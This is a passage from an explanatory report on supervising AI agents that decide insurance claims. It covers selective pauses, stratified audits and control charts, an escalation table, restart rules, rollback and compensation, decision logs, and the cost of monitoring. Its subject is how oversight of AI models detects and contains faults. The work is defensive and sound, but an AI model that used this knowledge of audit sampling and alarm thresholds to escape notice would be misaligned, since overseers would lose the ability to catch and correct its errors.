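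An insurer can often pause only some of the agent's decisions. If it pauses only denials, approved customers still get their money, and in a false alarm the only people who wait are the 20 or so a day whose claims the agent would have correctly denied. When the error is a wrong deductible, it is usually better to pay a customer $3,000 today and the missing $500 next week than to hold back the whole $3,500.

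Staff also have to do the agent's work while it is paused. If they take half an hour per claim, handling the faulty agent's 79 daily denials would take about 40 hours, or five people. Replacing the whole agent would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people. An insurer that has cut most of its claims staff can therefore cover only a small part of the agent's work, so it needs to be able to switch off one claim type or one action separately. Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, compared planning for a shutdown with planning for the sudden loss of a key employee.

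### After the action

The daily audit of 20 files, one from each claim type, remains the main defence against errors that look normal. Staff can also sort the same files by customer group, such as state, language, or whether the customer phoned or wrote. This adds no review time, but a second set of charts raises the false alarm rate from about one every two years to about one a year.

A separate program can compare what the agent told customers with what the system recorded. If a transcript contains "your new car is covered" and the policy doesn't show the car by the end of the day, the program sends the case to a person. It should also look for changes that no customer requested, and separately list calls that mention damage but lead to no claim. Advani's tests with simulated customers support checking the record instead of relying on a language model's reading of the conversation.

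Complaints usually arrive one at a time and may go to different departments. To see a pattern, the insurer has to match each complaint to the agent's log and group it with others that share a policy clause, model version or data source. Successful appeals and staff corrections belong in the same groups. In the Australian cases of the faulty annual statement and the unapplied discount codes, one complaint or conversation pointed to a much wider fault.

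Even if staff group matching complaints, they must still wait for customers to complain. If 1 per cent of affected customers complain, each after 60 days, as assumed earlier, staff who act on the third matching complaint would do so around day 65, and staff who wait for the tenth would act around day 77. By day 65 the agent would already have made about 3,800 extra wrong decisions.

### Escalating a suspected pattern

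The most useful step may be a quick check between the first suspicion and a pause. The table sets out one possible procedure.

| Evidence | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong decision | Correct it and log the suspected cause | Reviewer |
| Two errors in the same claim type within a week | Decide ten more recent cases again that day | Head of the audit team |
| Three of those ten wrong, or a control chart alarm | Stop the harmful action for that claim type | Claims manager on duty |
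| Circuit breaker limit crossed | Pause at once, then investigate | Software, then the claims manager |

After the faulty update, the second error would appear in the audit after about 3.3 days on average, and checking ten more files would confirm the problem 99 per cent of the time. At the normal error rate, three or more of the ten would be wrong only about once in 9,000 checks. Pairs of errors would arise by chance about four times a year across all claim types, so the extra checks would take about 20 hours a year. These figures are calculated and assume that reviewers recognise the errors.

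The claims manager should be able to pause the agent without permission from the team that runs it. That team, the compliance department and the staff who answer customers should be told the same day, as should the vendor if its model may be the cause. IMDA's framework similarly advises that less serious alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may require halting the agent until a person has assessed the problem.

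Restarting the agent should require more evidence than pausing it. Staff should first identify the cause of the errors, and the repaired version should pass a replay that includes the failed cases. The restart should then need approval from a manager whose targets don't depend on the agent. Once approved, the agent can handle 5 per cent of cases. Reviewers could check all five of its burst-pipe decisions each day, but even 20 correct decisions in a row would rule out only error rates above about 14 per cent. If nobody can find the cause, going back to the old version is safer.

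The Alibaba trial is the best evidence on single cases, as opposed to patterns. It favours early handovers, but the comparison behind that finding was not randomised.

### Rolling back

Returning the agent to an earlier version stops new errors but does not correct earlier ones. To undo those, the insurer has to deal with each action separately.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the person or system responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. If an agent adds the wrong car to a policy and someone notices within minutes, the error may meet all three. If the agent tells a mortgage lender that a home policy has ended, the lender may buy its own cover and charge the customer, and reinstating the policy will not cancel that charge. An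 email that reveals one customer's details to another can't be undone, even if the recipient deletes it.

Restoring a complete backup can cause new harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on files, restoring the saved copy erased later changes by other people. Merging the two versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to settle overlapping edits. An insurer that reset its policy database to the day before an update would lose every address change and new driver added since.

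The usual alternative to restoring the exact earlier state is a compensating action, which offsets the damage, for example by paying an underpaid customer the missing $500. *POLAR* (2026) describes an experimental system that prepares these actions in advance and runs them in reverse order if a task fails. Overpayments are harder to reverse fairly because customers may already have spent the money on repairs, so an insurer may do better to write them off.

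An insurer can do most of the planning for reversal before releasing an agent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that the share of a task's actions that are reversible depends on the tools available and is known before the agent starts. If a cancellation cannot be fully reversed, the insurer can delay it by a day or require approval.

### Finding and repaying affected customers

The quality of a look-back review depends on the logs. The insurer needs to record the model version, prompt and data behind each decision, as well as what the agent did and what it told the customer. The insurer should also keep a copy of each document the agent read, because the original may change. IMDA's framework advises ensuring that nobody can delete the record of a failure. Trout and colleagues add that investigators may need to rerun a prompt on the underlying model alone to find out whether the model or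 the insurer's own software caused the error.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over time, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that most systems cannot identify which decisions relied on a record that later proved false. An insurer whose system cannot do this would have to search all its claims to find the affected ones.

Good logs make the burst-pipe search simple. If the insurer stops the fault 12 days after the update, about 920 burst-pipe claims will have been denied. Staff can decide them all again in about 460 hours. They should not leave these decisions to the repaired agent, although its answers could help them choose which files to open first.

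The insurer should then pay without making customers apply. It can explain the mistake, the correction and the interest in a short letter, with a phone number for people whose losses go beyond the missing payment. Customers who missed an appeal deadline because of the error should get a new deadline. Each correction needs a unique payment number so that the insurer doesn't pay it twice.

The Medicaid and Texas corrections support this approach, although both involved ordinary software, not AI agents.

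### Four arrangements compared

In the running example, the agent wrongly denies an extra 59 burst-pipe claims a day at full volume. The comparison assumes that reviewers recognise every error, take half an hour per file and act only after an alarm from the earlier control charts. Under the complaints-only arrangement, staff act on the tenth matching complaint. The first three arrangements release the update to everyone at once. In the fourth, the update handles 5 per cent of cases for two weeks, and reviewers check an extra 20 of those cases a day.

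| Arrangement | Days to detection | Extra wrong decisions if the agent stops 5 days later | If it stops 1 day later | Audit hours a day | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints only | 77 | 4,800 | 4,600 | 0 | Depends on usual complaints |
| Random audit, one control chart | 9 | 810 | 580 | 10 | One in about 700 days |
| Stratified audit, 20 control charts | 7 | 690 | 450 | 10 | One in about 700 days |
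| Staged release at 5%, stratified audit | 7 | 34 | 23 | 20 during release, otherwise 10 | One in about 700 days, rarely more during a release |

Any regular audit prevents most of the harm. Staged release then cuts the remaining harm by a factor of 20, because the audit takes just as long to find the fault but far fewer people are affected in the meantime. Staged release doesn't help if the fault comes from a data feed or an unannounced vendor update that affects all cases at once.

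Stratifying the audit helps only modestly here because it covers just one file per claim type each day. Its larger advantage is that the alarm identifies the claim type, so the insurer can pause only the part of the agent that handles it. With the quick check after two similar errors, the stratified audit would detect the fault in 3.3 days instead of about 7. If the insurer stopped the agent a day later, the total would be about 260.

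All these figures are averages for one severe fault and reviewers who miss nothing. Detection would take longer with a smaller fault or less careful reviewers.

### Does monitoring cancel the savings?

A reasonable objection to these controls is that they require insurers to pay people to read claims, an expense that automation was meant to avoid. *Bounded Loops* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40 per cent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, partly because of rising costs and partly because of inadequate risk controls. The forecast therefore gives insurers little reason to save money by leaving the controls out.

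Whether the objection holds depends on the kind of monitoring. At half an hour per claim, the agent saves the invented insurer 1,000 hours of work a day. Staff would use up all of that time if they checked every decision as thoroughly as if they were making it themselves. The 3,150 daily approvals implied by Waghmare and Sufi's replay would take only 105 hours at two minutes each, or about a tenth of the saving.

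Audit samples take much less staff time. Auditing twenty files a day takes 10 hours, or 1 per cent of the hours saved, and a two-week staged release every month raises the average to about 1.5 per cent. Keeping enough people to handle 5 per cent of cases by hand takes more time, about 50 hours a day, but those people can do the audits on normal days, which also keeps them in practice. The total would then be about 5 per cent of the hours saved, plus the cost of software, log storage and running test cases.

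Early detection also saves work later. If complaints were the only warning and a fault ran for 82 days, staff would have to decide about 6,450 denials again, which would take around 3,200 hours. The stratified audit would reduce that to 460 hours. Catching one such fault early would therefore save about three-quarters of the hours the audit takes in a year.

Even so, the insurer's accounts are a poor guide to how much monitoring is worthwhile. At an average claim of $3,500, the insurer keeps about $200,000 a day from the wrong denials until someone notices. Most of the harm falls on households waiting for repairs, and the insurer may never pay for all of it.

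The objection is stronger for small companies. An insurer that makes 200 decisions a day saves 100 hours, so the same audit would take up 10 per cent of the time saved. If it checked only two files a day at random, it would need almost 90 days to detect the fault. By then it would have made about 520 extra wrong decisions, as many as the large insurer with its random audit, but among a tenth as many customers.

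Small insurers that use the same vendor's agent could combine their audit results. Ten of them, each checking two files a day, would together detect a shared fault in about nine days. They would need to use the same categories and the same definition of an error, and to trust the vendor or another organisation with evidence of their mistakes.
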